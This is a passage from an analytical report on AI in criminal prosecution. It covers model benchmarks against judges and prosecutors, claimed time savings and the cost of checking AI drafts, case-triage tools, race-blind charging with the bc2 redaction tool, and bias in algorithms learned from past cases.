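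An experiment on judges shows how much the human benchmark matters. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied whether precedent supported upholding the conviction and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. Sympathy had no legal bearing on the appeal, but it influenced the judges, who also gave precedent less weight than the law required. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored the sympathetic details, much as law students had done in the same experiment. Tests on many other models largely confirmed this result.

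On a benchmark built from the judges' decisions, GPT-4o would have lost points for applying the law correctly. Posner and Saran do not conclude that it was the better judge, since most people would not consider the students qualified to be judges, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether a good judge sometimes bends a rule to avoid a bad result. Their study also covers only one case, an appeal in which somebody else had already settled the facts.

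Whether prosecutors should ignore sympathy depends on the stage of the decision. A suspect's remorse should not affect their judgment of whether the evidence proves the offence, so a machine that disregards it has an advantage there. But remorse and compensation may be what they should consider when deciding whether to bring a case they can prove. The models tested on PDP-Bench scored low on discretion, and in the traffic case the best of them gave such facts less weight than the prosecutors did.

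Other weaknesses in the tests make the models look better than they would in a prosecutor's office. PDP-Bench takes its facts from prosecutors' finished decisions, as the prosecutors had accepted them. Legal experts removed phrases that gave the answer away, but where the facts were too brief to support the outcome, they also added what was missing. A working prosecutor gets the police file and has to notice, for example, that nobody has asked whether Paul could have caught the infection from someone else. PDP-Bench also doesn't test the choice between a more and a less serious charge, which was the whole difficulty in Albuquerque.

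Some of the models' failures would be errors in any prosecutor's office, however the test is scored. One is misreading which statute applies to a village officer. Another is barely changing a recommendation when key evidence may be inadmissible, although the only model known to have done so on this scale is long out of date. Better models may stop making such errors, and supervisors can check for them because a lawyer can say what the right answer was.

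Discretionary decisions need another kind of test. Researchers could give the same complete files to several prosecutors and a model, have each decide independently and give reasons, and ask a panel to grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. They could also change one fact at a time, as in the war crimes experiment, to see whether the model and the prosecutors respond to the facts that should matter and ignore the rest. If the panel rated the model's reasons as highly as the prosecutors', and the model disagreed with the prosecutors no more than they disagreed with each other, an office could no longer cite competence as a reason to have humans make charging decisions.

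## How much time AI saves prosecutors, and what the checking costs

A system that decides no better than a prosecutor may still be worth using if it is much faster. This efficiency argument depends on four claims all being true: prosecutors have more work than they can handle, AI reduces the time each case takes, checking the AI's work takes less time than the AI saves, and the time left over improves justice. An office could save thousands of hours without treating anyone more fairly, or it could have a severe backlog that the software does not reduce.

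Law360's *Leveson Warns Justice System Faces Disaster Without AI* (2026) reports that Brian Leveson, a former senior judge, warned that prosecutors face "disaster" if they cannot use AI to process the digital material in complex cases. The average English fraud case contains over four million documents, according to the Home Office's July 2026 announcement, *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*. At ten seconds a document, one person would need more than 11,000 hours to look at them all, or six to seven years of full-time work. For such cases, the realistic alternatives to AI are a keyword search, a partial reading or no prosecution.

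### Whether prosecutors have too much work

The workload claim has the best support. This table shows how the work of the Crown Prosecution Service grew over three years.

| | 2023-24 | 2024-25 | 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging decisions | 204,772 | 226,394 | 235,917 |
| Suspects charged | 134,848 | 149,411 | 156,318 |
| Prosecutions completed in magistrates' courts | 348,268 | 372,431 | 407,112 |
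| Prosecutions completed in the Crown Court | 71,133 | 77,142 | 79,478 |

Stephen Parkinson, the current head of the CPS, gave Parliament more dramatic figures in the Justice Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He said workload had risen 63% in magistrates' courts and 23% in the Crown Court over three years, while resources had grown 10%. He was probably counting open cases, since completed cases rose much less.

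But a shortage of prosecutors' time is only one reason cases are slow. Cases also wait for courtrooms, and software that helps a prosecutor charge someone faster doesn't shorten that wait. The Crown Prosecution Service had 87,469 open Crown Court cases in March 2025, about twice the 44,317 it had just before the pandemic, according to its *Performance analysis* for 2024-25. In the last quarter of that year it received 21,683 Crown Court cases and finished 19,275. Parkinson told the committee that courts were listing some trials for 2030.

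Police files cause delays too. In 2024-25, only about 60% met the agreed standard, and prosecutors needed further information in 35% of cases. A chatbot can write a fluent memorandum even when a witness statement is missing, but an officer still has to take the statement. Software that checks each file for gaps as it arrives might help more, because the police would hear about them the same day.

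Some of the work may be unnecessary. Prosecutors decide against charging in about one in five of the cases police send them, and the Home Office cites an estimate that in 2022-23 officers spent 532,000 hours on disclosure work and files for cases that prosecutors then closed. In a pilot in Merseyside and Cheshire, police no longer have to send prosecutors a schedule of unused material until a suspect has been charged. This rule change saves time without AI on every case that prosecutors decline.

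Hiring is the other obvious remedy, but it is slow. The Crown Prosecution Service spent about £57 million less than its day-to-day budget in 2025-26, partly because it filled fewer vacancies than forecast.

### Promised hours and measured hours

On the first page of its 2025-26 report, the CPS says that new digital tools saved 3.4 million hours. It has more than 8,000 staff, so this would be around 425 hours each, or about a quarter of a working year. The detailed figures are much smaller. A casework app saved 235,000 hours and a task-management app saved 4,600. The CPS also processed 3.2 million emails automatically, which would add about 29,000 hours at the previous year's rate, when 2.2 million automated emails saved a little over 20,000. Together these savings come to less than a tenth of the 3.4 million hours.

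Even the smaller total is mostly time saved by ordinary software, such as automatically filled forms. The same report describes the service as still piloting AI.

The Crown Prosecution Service's *Correspondence Drafting Tool*, a public record from August 2025, describes an AI tool that helps staff write letters. GPT-4 helps to choose a template and puts legal language into plain English, using details from the case system. A member of staff then reviews and corrects the draft, and others approve it. Thirty people were using the tool, which had handled 230 requests and produced about 19,850 tokens (the word fragments that language models work with), or roughly 65 words per request. The record lists reduced time among the benefits but gives no figure, and generating 65 words seems unlikely to save much time when several people have to check them. The better reason for the tool may be that it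 avoids the errors staff made when they copied details by hand.

More than 400 CPS staff also tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2024, for tasks such as summarising case notes, according to Government Transformation's *CPS trials AI tool to transform routine correspondence*. Other British departments have reported the time saved in similar trials. Arzilli, Lynch and Page's *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* found that staff at the Department for Work and Pensions saved an average of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. The Ministry of Justice reports about 30 minutes a day from its own pilot. These savings, between 4% and 7% of a working day, are welcome but far too small to close the gap that Parkinson described.

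The Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 Copilot licences for three months from October 2024 (Thomas and Woolgar 2025, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*). Many users noticed they were saving time, but the evaluation found no improvement in productivity (Civil Service World, *Copilot*). Some users also saw made-up content in Copilot's output.

None of these trials measured how long a charging decision takes. They also tested office assistants from 2024 or soon after, and a current model that can read a whole case file might save a prosecutor hours rather than minutes. No prosecution service appears to have published data on how much time such a model saves, so the claim that AI greatly cuts the time per case is plausible but unproven.

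### Body cameras, recorded calls and phones

Large savings are easiest to imagine in evidence review. In KSL's *Salt Lake County prosecutors using AI to review evidence*, from October 2026, District Attorney Sim Gill describes a call where five officers wearing cameras spend 45 minutes, which leaves the prosecutor with nearly four hours of video. Software transcribes the recordings, makes the words searchable and points the attorney to moments that may matter, which the attorney then watches. Gill said his office does not use AI to write court motions or make substantive legal decisions, so this use is assistance rather than recommendation.

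Suppose the software picks out 20 minutes from the five recordings. The attorney saves almost three and a half hours, and she can check the transcript of those 20 minutes as she watches. But she can't tell whether the software missed something. If a suspect raises his hands without speaking, the transcript won't show it, and a bystander may say something important that only the third camera picks up. To be sure the software missed nothing, she would have to watch the rest, and then she would have saved no time.

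Recorded phone calls raise the same problem, although there are no pictures to miss. Seized phones are harder to review because they hold so much more. English police now have to process and summarise every potentially relevant file by hand. Under the July 2026 reforms, software would identify, sort and compile the files, and a new national centre called PoliceAI will pilot automatic summaries. The Home Office expects the centre's work as a whole to save police, rather than prosecutors, six million hours a year by 2028.

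The defence has to review the same recordings. In Ventura County, California, the district attorney and the public defender appeared together at a forum in November 2026, and Pacific Coast Business Times' *AI used cautiously by VC prosecutors, public defenders* (2026) reports that AI has advantages and drawbacks for both offices. If only the prosecution could afford such tools, becoming more efficient would also give it more power over defendants.

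### A weekly list of 300 files in Zacatecas

AI can also save time by showing prosecutors which file to open next. In August 2024, the state prosecutor's office in Zacatecas, Mexico, still had roughly 55,000 open investigations from previous years. Each month it registered an average of 1,831 new cases, formally closed 746 and resolved another 217 through alternatives such as settlements. In *Designing AI for Prosecutorial Governance*, Sobrino, Hernández and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built with the office to help its intake unit.

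The system uses the case database, which records events such as transfers, arrests and court referrals, but not the documents in the file. Every week it estimates the chance that each open case will leave the unit within six months, then lists the 300 most likely to leave. Staff can ignore the list. On past data, about 74% of the listed cases did leave within six months, compared with 26% of cases picked at random. Ranking cases by how often similar crimes had closed in the past did no better than chance.

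About 220 of the 300 predictions were right, compared with 77 for a random list. It is less clear whether this saves any time. A case counted as finalised if the unit either closed it or transferred it to another unit, which would then have to work on it. The strongest predictor was the number of times a case had been restarted in the past year, and a case is restarted when it moves between units. To some extent, then, the model predicts that cases that have moved recently will move again. Many of the 220 would have left the unit even without the list.

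Sobrino and colleagues planned a randomised trial to test whether the list makes a difference. Each week for six weeks, the system would select the 600 most promising cases and mark a random 300 for priority review, leaving the other 300 to the normal process. The researchers would then follow all 3,600 cases for six months. They do not appear to have published results yet.

The same prosecutors handle both groups, which weakens the design. If they spend an extra hour on marked files and an hour less on unmarked ones, the marked files will close sooner and the trial will show a benefit, even though the office closes no more cases than before. Comparing the unit's total closures before and after, or introducing the list in some units and not others, would help rule this out.

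The bottom of the ranking may be more useful. The system also lists the 1,000 cases least likely to finish, and about 319 of these appear to have passed the legal time limit for prosecution. A lawyer has to confirm this because the database lacks the details needed to calculate the limit exactly. Closing an expired case takes little work and removes it from the backlog permanently. But if a stalled case is still within the limit, a prosecutor who sees its low score may leave it until it expires.

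### Reviewing some arrests sooner

In some American cities, people spend days in jail after an arrest while prosecutors decide whether to charge them. In *Guiding Prosecutorial Decisions with an Interpretable Statistical Model*, Lin, Chohlas-Wood and Goel (2019) studied felony arrests in one large, unnamed city between 2012 and 2017. Prosecutors never charged almost half of the people arrested. Of those they let go, 96% had been detained for at least 24 hours and 30% for at least 72 hours.

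Much of the delay occurred because prosecutors usually waited for a final police summary, which came close to the legal deadline and mostly repeated earlier reports. In 90% of cases, all the other reports had arrived within eight hours of booking.

Lin and colleagues propose that the office score each case once those eight hours have passed. A case starts with four points and loses points for facts that make a charge more likely: one for each felony case against the suspect in the past year, one for each assault or drug charge, two for each theft charge, and four if there are three or more charges in total. A suspect with no recent record would score 3 for a single assault charge and −6 for three theft charges. Each day, after finishing their required work, prosecutors would review the highest-scoring cases early and ask the jail to release anyone they expected not to charge. They would make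 the final decision when the police summary arrived, and police could re-arrest the person if prosecutors then decided to charge.

The checklist is simple enough to use with pen and paper. Given one case that prosecutors dropped and one that they charged, it scores the dropped case higher about 75% of the time. The best machine-learning model, which also used the text of police reports, did so 83% of the time, but the two would have cut jail time by similar amounts. Lin and colleagues estimate that with five early reviews a day, people whom prosecutors never charged would have spent about 35% less time in jail. Releasing people sooner did not seem to lead to more crime. Of those held for one night, 33% were arrested again within a year, compared with 32% of similar people held for longer.

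These estimates come from old records, and nobody had tried the scheme. They assume that prosecutors who looked at cases early would have released everyone whose case the office later dropped. Real prosecutors might be more cautious, at least with assaults, which often score high because they are hard to prove rather than because they are minor.

The scheme also takes up prosecutors' time. A full charging review takes one to two hours, so five extra reviews could take up to ten hours a day, and prosecutors would have to look at each case again later. This office could absorb the work because it kept spare staff for busy days. The benefits go to the arrestees, their families and their employers. Lin and colleagues point out that prosecutors do not pay for the jail and so may not support the scheme. An office that judged AI only by the hours it saved prosecutors would reject one of its most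 humane uses.

### The net time saved on a file

For drafting, a simple formula shows whether AI saves an office time on a particular case:

net time saved = D − R − (p × C)

D is the reading and writing time the AI's draft replaces, and R is the time a prosecutor spends reviewing the draft. The chance that an error survives the review is p, and C is the time it takes to correct that error. The numbers in this table are invented.

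| File | D | R | p | C | Net time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, full review | 35 minutes | 12 minutes | 2% | 5 hours | 17 minutes |
| Complex, full review | 9.5 hours | 8 hours | 5% | 40 hours | −0.5 hours |
| Complex, quick review | 9.5 hours | 2 hours | 10% | 40 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Complex, no review | 9.5 hours | 0 hours | 14% | 40 hours | 3.9 hours |

The routine file is a shoplifting case with a short police report and three minutes of video. A prosecutor can compare the draft with the whole file in 12 minutes. Errors add an expected six minutes (2% of five hours), which leaves a saving of 17 minutes.

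Most of the work in the complex case is reading. To check that the draft has left nothing out, the prosecutor has to read nearly everything she would have read without AI, which takes eight hours. Including the expected time lost to errors, the office spends half an hour more on the case than it would have without AI.

A quick review turns the loss into a saving of three and a half hours but doubles the chance of an error. Dropping the review saves slightly more time. Over 100 such files, full review takes 800 hours and prevents nine errors. That is about 89 hours per error prevented, while fixing an error takes only 40. A manager who counts only the office's hours will therefore conclude that prosecutors should stop reviewing the drafts. As AI makes fewer errors, checking will look even harder to justify by that measure.

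In the formula, C leaves out the harm that errors do to people outside the office, such as a wrongly charged suspect who loses a job or spends months in custody. Errors that nobody discovers have no consequences for the office. If the software overlooks a message that would have cleared the defendant, and the defence never finds it either, the office will record a quick and successful prosecution. With this example's figures, full review is worthwhile if each error does harm equivalent to more than 89 hours of work, which a wrongful charge could easily do.

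Some checks are quick, however. Checking that a cited case exists takes a minute or two, and LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026) reports that CPS lawyers cited two fake cases to the High Court. A draft is also quick to verify if it gives a page number or video timestamp for every factual statement. Checking for omissions uses up the time AI saves, and a better layout does little to speed that up.

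English policy is already moving away from human review in the largest cases. An article from the Society for Computers and Law says the July 2026 reforms will, for the first time, officially allow the prosecution to identify material as relevant or disclosable without any human review. This would replace people in one task, though they would still make the charging decision. It is hard to argue that a person should review everything in a case with four million documents, because no one would read them all.

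One compromise is for a lawyer to check a random sample of the documents that the software sets aside as irrelevant. Suppose there are 3.9 million of them and she reads 1,000, which takes about 17 hours at a minute each. If she finds nothing relevant, she can be about 95% confident that the software wrongly set aside no more than 0.3% of the pile. But that could still be 11,700 documents, and one of them could clear the defendant. Letting the defence run its own searches over the same material would add some protection, because the defence knows what it is looking for.

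### More care or more charges

Whether the saved hours improve justice depends on what happens to them. The office could spend longer on each case or charge more people, or the government could cut the office's budget.

The CPS depends on the police for its cases, so it cannot simply go looking for more people to charge. About 66% of its decisions ended in a charge in each of the three years in the table above, even as the casework app spread and the number of decisions rose by 15%. This suggests that prosecutors used the extra capacity to keep up with their growing workload. The share of charging decisions made within 28 days rose from 67% to 71% in 2025-26, although new staff and a new way of prioritising urgent cases may explain some of the increase.

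Offices that turn away provable cases for lack of time could instead use AI to charge more of them. If an American district attorney declines most minor thefts because each takes a prosecutor three hours, software that cuts this to one hour would let the office charge three times as many, which some shopkeepers would welcome. But lack of time also forces prosecutors to ask which cases matter, if only crudely. When charging takes less time, an office has to decide deliberately which provable cases to leave alone, and the models' low scores for discretionary decisions suggest that AI is not yet a good guide to that.

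More charges would also lengthen the queue for trial unless courts could hear more cases. Parkinson told the Justice Committee that as delays grow, more victims withdraw from their cases. The Crown Prosecution Service believes that long waits also discourage defendants from pleading guilty early, which adds more trials to the queue. Past a certain point, charging more people could therefore reduce the number of guilty people convicted.

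Spending the saved time on more careful decisions looks like the better choice in England. In 2025-26, prosecutors dropped 46,664 cases in magistrates' courts and 12,458 in the Crown Court after the suspect had been charged. Some collapsed because a victim or witness withdrew, which no prosecutor could have foreseen. Others had weaknesses that a longer look at the file might have revealed before anyone was charged. In magistrates' courts in 2024-25, more than a quarter of dropped cases lasted until at least the third hearing. If an extra half hour at the charging stage prevented even one in ten of the 59,000 dropped cases, almost 6,000 people a year would avoid a prosecution that would later be dropped, and the courts would have more time for other cases. Spending an extra half hour on each charging decision made in 2025-26 would take about 118,000 hours, or half of what the CPS says its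 casework app saved that year.

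## Fairness in charging, and what AI does to it

A prosecutor's office can save time and make fewer errors overall while treating some suspects worse than others. Fair charging can mean treating like cases alike, not disadvantaging anyone because of race or another protected trait, or considering each suspect as an individual. An AI can be perfectly consistent and still fail to meet the other two standards.

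Suppose a city's software charges every shoplifting suspect who has at least two earlier arrests and drops all other shoplifting cases. Police catch 100 people in each of two neighbourhoods for similar thefts. In the neighbourhood they patrol heavily, where most residents are Black, 40 of the 100 already have two arrests. In the other, where most residents are white, only 10 do. The software is consistent, because two people with the same record always get the same result, but it charges four times as many people in the Black neighbourhood for similar conduct. It also charges a woman who took baby formula the week she left a violent husband, and whose earlier arrests were both mistakes, because the rule considers only the number of earlier arrests.

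In American law, disparate treatment means deciding differently because of a person's race, which the Constitution forbids. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule burdens one group more than another. The software's rule does not use race, so there is no disparate treatment, but the impact is plainly unequal.

Consistency and individual attention also conflict. A prosecutor needs discretion to spare the woman with the baby formula, but the same discretion lets him spare suspects who remind him of his own children.

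### What studies find about human prosecutors

Research on whether race affects charging gives mixed results. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) singles out a study in which Starr and Rehavi followed 36,659 people through the US federal system from arrest to sentence. They traced the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences mainly to the prosecutor's initial charges, specifically those with a mandatory minimum sentence. But MacDonald and Raphael found little evidence that San Francisco's prosecutors treated suspects differently by race, and a few other studies found that prosecutors favoured minority suspects.

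Most of these studies compare suspects whose cases look similar in the data and attribute any remaining difference to race. That is risky, because "assault" covers both a shove and a broken jaw, and a database may not record which it was. Robertson, Baughman and Wright avoided this problem in *Race and Class* by giving prosecutors a written case and randomly varying the defendant's race and social class. They found no evidence of racial bias in charging. The case was hypothetical, though, and prosecutors may take more care over it than over real cases on a busy day. The California Department of Justice's *Race-Blind Charging Guidelines* (2024) cite research suggesting that unconscious bias is most likely when prosecutors make many quick decisions.

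Prosecutors also differ from one another. Some of the New Orleans screeners charged more often than others. Tambornino's *Justice without Sight* describes a study of 336,000 North Carolina cases by Hannah Shaffer, which found that Black defendants with criminal records went to prison less often than similar white defendants when their prosecutors blamed racial disparities on racial bias. Similar defendants may therefore be treated inconsistently depending on who happens to get the file, even if the differences cancel out across the state.

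Few offices could say how large such differences are. Besiki Kutateladze, who studies prosecutors at Florida International University, notes in the Gordon Institute's *AI Is Here to Stay. Prosecutors Should Adopt Its Metrics Prowess* that most of the more than 2,300 local prosecutors' offices in the United States cannot afford data analysts. Their leaders may not know how often their office files charges, let alone how its lawyers compare with one another.

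Defendants can seldom find out either. To get a court to order the government to hand over evidence of selective prosecution, they must first show that prosecutors did not charge similar suspects, which is hard to do without the government's records. According to Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, the Supreme Court has only once found that the enforcement of a criminal law violated equal protection, in 1886.

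### California's blind first decision

California has tried to prevent bias by limiting what prosecutors see. *Assembly Bill No. 2778* (2022), which the legislature passed unanimously, has required race-blind charging since January 2025. Prosecutors make a first charging decision based on a police report from which their office has removed race and its most direct indicators.

The office must remove names, stated race or ethnicity, and descriptions of skin colour for suspects, victims and witnesses. In an example from the state's guidelines, a robbery victim describes a Black man in jean shorts and a red tank top, and the police stop someone who fits the description. The redacted version keeps the clothing, replaces the race with a label, and calls the two men Person 1 and Person 2. The prosecutor can still follow who did what and judge whether the description matches.

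At this stage the prosecutor records whether to charge the suspect, but does not choose an offence. The same prosecutor then reads the full file, including names, photographs and video, and makes the ordinary charging decision. If the second decision reverses the first, the prosecutor must write down why. Once the case is over, the office must release that explanation on request unless a legal privilege protects it. The California Department of Justice expects some decisions to change for good reasons, for example because a video reveals a defence.

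The law has a large gap because it lets prosecutors see the suspect's race when they choose the offence. Starr and Rehavi traced the racial disparity in federal sentences to this choice. The required record covers only a change between charging and not charging. If a prosecutor had a minor charge in mind during the blind review and moved to a serious one after seeing the suspect's photograph, the record would not show it.

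Offices may also exclude whole classes of crime from race-blind review, including homicides, hate crimes, domestic violence, sex crimes, gang crimes and fights caught on video. Some exclusions make sense, such as hate crimes, where race is part of the evidence. But together the exclusions remove many of the cases with the longest sentences. The San Bernardino County District Attorney excludes all of these classes, plus identity theft and computer fraud. In *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif*, Poggio (2025) reports a partial defence from Alex Chohlas-Wood, a New York University professor whose team built the most widely used redaction tool. He argues that prosecutors review serious cases more deliberately, so blinding helps most with casual decisions, where unconscious bias is more likely.

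### How bc2 redacts a report

Redacting every report by hand would take too long, and a simple word search doesn't work because "will" can be a suspect's name or a verb, and "black" can describe a man or his car. Prosecutors in half of California's 58 counties use an AI tool called bc2 to redact reports. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested how well it works. They also built bc2, so they were assessing their own product, although they have made the software public and printed its instructions.

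bc2 first uses a Microsoft text-recognition model to turn the report into plain text, including scanned and handwritten pages. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then picks out the passages written in full sentences and leaves behind the forms, which contain fields such as race and date of birth. In a separate step, GPT-4.1 replaces names, races, some physical descriptions and locations with labels such as "Victim 1" or "Street 1". The software keeps a list of the people it has already labelled, so that the same person has the same label throughout a long report or across several documents. It also translates foreign-language phrases into English, since a witness's language can reveal ethnicity.

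Finally, the software compares the new text with the original. If more than about 10% of the characters differ, not counting the expected labels, it rejects the result and tries again. This should catch a model that adds or drops long passages. A missing "not" would pass this check, but the prosecutor would see the original wording at the second review.

To test the tool, Walia and colleagues collected 4,879 police reports from 239 jurisdictions in 42 states. They checked its redactions in 1,067 of these, leaving out short reports and any in which names already appeared to be blacked out. After redaction, 96.7% contained none of the information that California requires offices to remove. This is a strict measure, because one missed name in a 10,000-word report counts as a failure.

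The researchers used a newer model, GPT-5.5, to look for the misses, and a person checked 103 reports so that the team could correct for the model's mistakes. Only 25 of these were as long as the reports in the main test, so the correction is rough. The researchers had also used the same reports to find and fix bc2's errors, which they acknowledge may make the final result look too good.

Prosecutors used bc2 for blind reviews of at least 119,030 cases in 2025, about half of them in Los Angeles County. The offices that supplied figures had referred about 164,000 cases for blind review, but more than a quarter never received one. Los Angeles did not give reasons. In other offices, the most common reason was that the prosecutor already knew, or had seen, who was involved.

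According to the offices' reports, redaction was incomplete in 0.7% of the cases that bc2 processed. That figure appears to count the Los Angeles cases, even though Los Angeles did not report its errors. Without the Los Angeles cases, the rate is about 1.6%.

### The clues that remain

A report can comply with the law and still reveal a suspect's race. In a segregated city, the name of a street or a shop may be enough. Walia and colleagues had a language model rate such clues in 1,445 reports, then used the ratings to predict whether the arrested person was white. The table shows how often the predictions would correctly identify which of two reports from the same county was about a white person and which was about a non-white person. Random guessing would be right half the time.

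| Information available | Correct |
|---|---|
| Full report | 82% |
| Report redacted as the law requires | 70% |
| Report redacted as bc2 is designed to do | 63% |
| Only basic facts, such as the alleged offence | 53% |

Prosecutors have to know the alleged offence, so redaction could lower the figure only to about 53%. The legal minimum leaves it about 17 points higher. bc2 also hides locations, hairstyles, and hair and eye colour, which removes 43.1% of that gap. Compared with the full report, the legal minimum removes about 40% of the removable racial signal, and bc2 removes about two thirds. The researchers suggest that California add locations and more physical descriptions to its list.

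These percentages are based on the assumption that every redaction succeeds and on a language model's judgment of the clues. A prosecutor who has read one county's police reports for twenty years might recognise a neighbourhood from the description of a car park. Some clues also have to stay, such as a victim's exact words in dialect, because changing them could change the evidence.

Hiding race could even backfire. Walia and colleagues point out that where most suspects belong to a disadvantaged group, prosecutors may assume that every anonymous suspect does, and so treat everyone equally but more harshly.

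### Whether blind review changes who gets charged

No published study has shown that blind review reduces racial disparities in charging. In the first pilot, which San Francisco began in 2019, prosecutors completed just over 400 blind reviews. They eventually charged 57% of these cases, compared with 52% of cases without a blind review. After adjusting for differences between the cases, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found no statistically significant effect. They had not expected a large one, because the office's earlier decisions showed little evidence of racial bias.

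But the pilot was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The adjusted odds of a charge could have been anywhere from 40% lower to 40% higher with blind review. Before adjustment, prosecutors charged 68% of cases involving Hispanic suspects after a blind review, compared with 51% without one, the opposite of what supporters of the law would hope for. After adjustment, the difference could not be distinguished from chance, and the researchers had relied partly on names to identify Hispanic suspects.

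Prosecutors were also harsher before they saw the full file. They favoured charging in 68% of the blind reviews, and changed their answer in about a third of all cases. Later evidence may explain most of the difference. The researchers also suggest that prosecutors may feel less sympathy for a suspect with no name or personal details. If so, blinding protects against racial bias but leads prosecutors to give each suspect less individual attention.

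Yolo County, which adopted the system in 2021, has reported similar results. Its district attorney, Jeff Reisig, told GCN (2021) that he had seen no evidence that prosecutors changed their minds after learning a suspect's race. He later told Poggio that a study of the county's data had found no significant racial difference in charging. However, Yolo volunteered for the experiment, and offices that volunteer may have the least bias to remove.

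A much larger trial should give a better answer. *Blind Justice*, a registered research plan by Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023), proposed randomly assigning about 49,000 cases in five offices to blind or ordinary review. The team calculated that if blinding nearly eliminated a racial gap of 2.75 percentage points, the trial would have an 81% chance of detecting the change. They had finished the trial by September 2026, but their paper on bc2 does not give the results. In the Arnold Ventures interview *Could AI Help Make Prosecutors’ Decisions Race-Blind*, Chohlas-Wood said his nightmare was a well-intentioned policy that made things worse.

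Blind review would take time and money even if it had no effect. District attorneys told the researchers informally that it adds about 20% to the time they spend on a case. San Francisco's office said it could not start without another $1.4 million and about seven more staff. Staff at the Commission on State Mandates recommended in *Race-Blind Charging, 24-TC-07* (2026) that the state reimburse local offices for most of the new work.

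Brendon Woods, the chief public defender of Alameda County, objects that the cases prosecutors receive still come from overpoliced neighbourhoods where most residents are Black or brown. He is right that blinding a prosecutor does not change who gets arrested. It can prevent disparate treatment in charging, but much of the disparate impact arises earlier.

Shaffer warns that blinding could also stop prosecutors who now use their discretion to offset racial disparities. California's version does not stop them entirely, because they learn the suspect's race at the second review. But a prosecutor who then dropped the case for that reason would have to explain the change in writing. People who think prosecutors should correct for biased policing will see this limit as a loss, while those who think prosecutors should ignore race altogether will see it as the purpose of the law.

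### What a system learns from past cases

bc2 is a form of assistance, since it decides what the prosecutor reads first and offers no view on the charge. A system that recommends or makes charging decisions usually has to learn from past cases, and those cases may reflect biased policing or biased charging. Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out*, a 2019 law review article, compares prediction to a mirror held up to the past. If the police arrested Black people more often in the past, an accurate program will predict that they will be arrested more often in future.

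If 100 people commit a crime in each of two groups of 1,000, but the police catch 50 of the offenders in one group and 25 in the other, a program trained on the arrests will rate people in the heavily policed group as twice as dangerous. Hiding people's group from the program doesn't solve the problem if their addresses or earlier arrests reveal it. Designers could correct the numbers if they knew how many people in each group had offended, but they usually don't. The New Orleans model, which ranked suspects by their risk of rearrest, is open to this objection.

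Mayson writes about predictions of future crime, but a program that imitates charging decisions would have a related problem. If an office used to charge Black suspects on thinner evidence, the program could learn to accept thinner evidence in cases like theirs. This isn't inevitable. Pulvino's experiment found almost no racial gap in ChatGPT's memos, though nobody had trained that model on a particular office's decisions.

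Designers cannot simply require equal results, because different measures of equality can conflict. In an invented example, a system reviews 1,000 suspects from each of two groups. In both groups, it finds 80% of the suspects who deserve prosecution, and 80% of its recommendations to charge are right.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects who deserve prosecution | 500 | 200 |
| Correct recommendations to charge | 400 | 160 |
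| Wrong recommendations to charge | 100 | 40 |
| Suspects who should not face charges | 500 | 800 |
| Share of those it wrongly recommends charging | 20% | 5% |

The system is equally accurate for both groups by the first two measures, yet a suspect in group A who should go free is four times as likely as one in group B to be wrongly recommended for prosecution. The designers could reduce that gap by requiring stronger evidence in group A, but then the system would miss more people in that group who should be prosecuted. Somebody has to choose which kind of equality matters most, and Mayson says the law gives no useful guidance.

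Mayson expects human predictions to be just as unequal as those of algorithms, because people also rely on the past, and harder to inspect. She therefore does not conclude that people should make the predictions instead, and she compares rejecting algorithms to exchanging a precise mirror for a cloudy one. If she is right, learned bias is a reason to be careful with any prediction, but not a reason to prefer a human prosecutor. This weakens one objection to replacement but does not show that replacement would be fairer. Because the evidence on charging is mixed, it is hard to know whether people and programs are equally biased, and the answer may differ between offices.

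She proposes changing how officials use predictions. An office could use a high risk score to offer someone drug treatment or help with housing, rather than to justify a charge. The score might still be distorted, but people whose risk it overstated would get help they didn't need instead of being needlessly prosecuted.

### Auditing the software and auditing the office

Software is easier to test for bias than a prosecutor. An auditor can give a program the same file a thousand times and change only the suspect's race. A prosecutor given the same test would remember the file and guess what the auditor was looking for.

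It may also be easier to correct. The first version of bc2 left some race-related information in 30% of reports, partly because it sometimes missed abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man. Better instructions cut the failure rate to 6.7%, a figure that includes missed locations as well as information the law covers. People may respond less readily to correction. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *Judges’ awareness of racial bias does not mitigate disparities* (2026), the Harvard professor Will Dobbie found that most judges misjudged the racial disparity in their own pretrial release decisions, and that telling them about it did not change their behaviour. The finding concerns judges rather than prosecutors and conflicts with earlier research, but it suggests that an office can't rely on awareness alone.

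This argument would support replacement as well as assistance. If human bias is harder to correct than a program's, giving a person the final decision could restore the bias the designers had removed. But a missed name in a police report is a clear error that someone can write an instruction to fix. A biased charging decision is harder to identify, especially when people disagree about what fair treatment would have been.

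An audit also requires access to the system and somebody with the power to act on the results. A program loses most of its advantage over a prosecutor if its vendor won't let anyone examine it. In *Progressive Algorithms*, Ravid and Haim (2022) describe a conflict between reform-minded elected prosecutors, who present human discretion as the solution to problems in criminal justice, and algorithmic reforms, which treat it as the problem. They argue that voters can remove an elected prosecutor, whereas algorithms shift responsibility towards private developers and produce results that only a few experts can evaluate. They want any combination of the two reforms to put accountability, transparency and democratic control first.

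A program with the same prejudice as a human prosecutor would harm more suspects, because it would handle cases across the county and not only hers. But the larger number of cases would also make the pattern easier to detect.

An office can get some of these benefits without letting software decide anything. Kutateladze, in the Gordon Institute article, proposes comparing prosecutors' decisions with an AI's to find unusual cases and racial disparities. Suppose a model trained on an office's shoplifting cases predicts charges in 60 of the 100 cases that one prosecutor handled, but she charged 80. Her supervisor could read the files where her decision differed from the prediction and check whether Black suspects were overrepresented among them. This is assistance, because the software is used to check decisions that people have already made.

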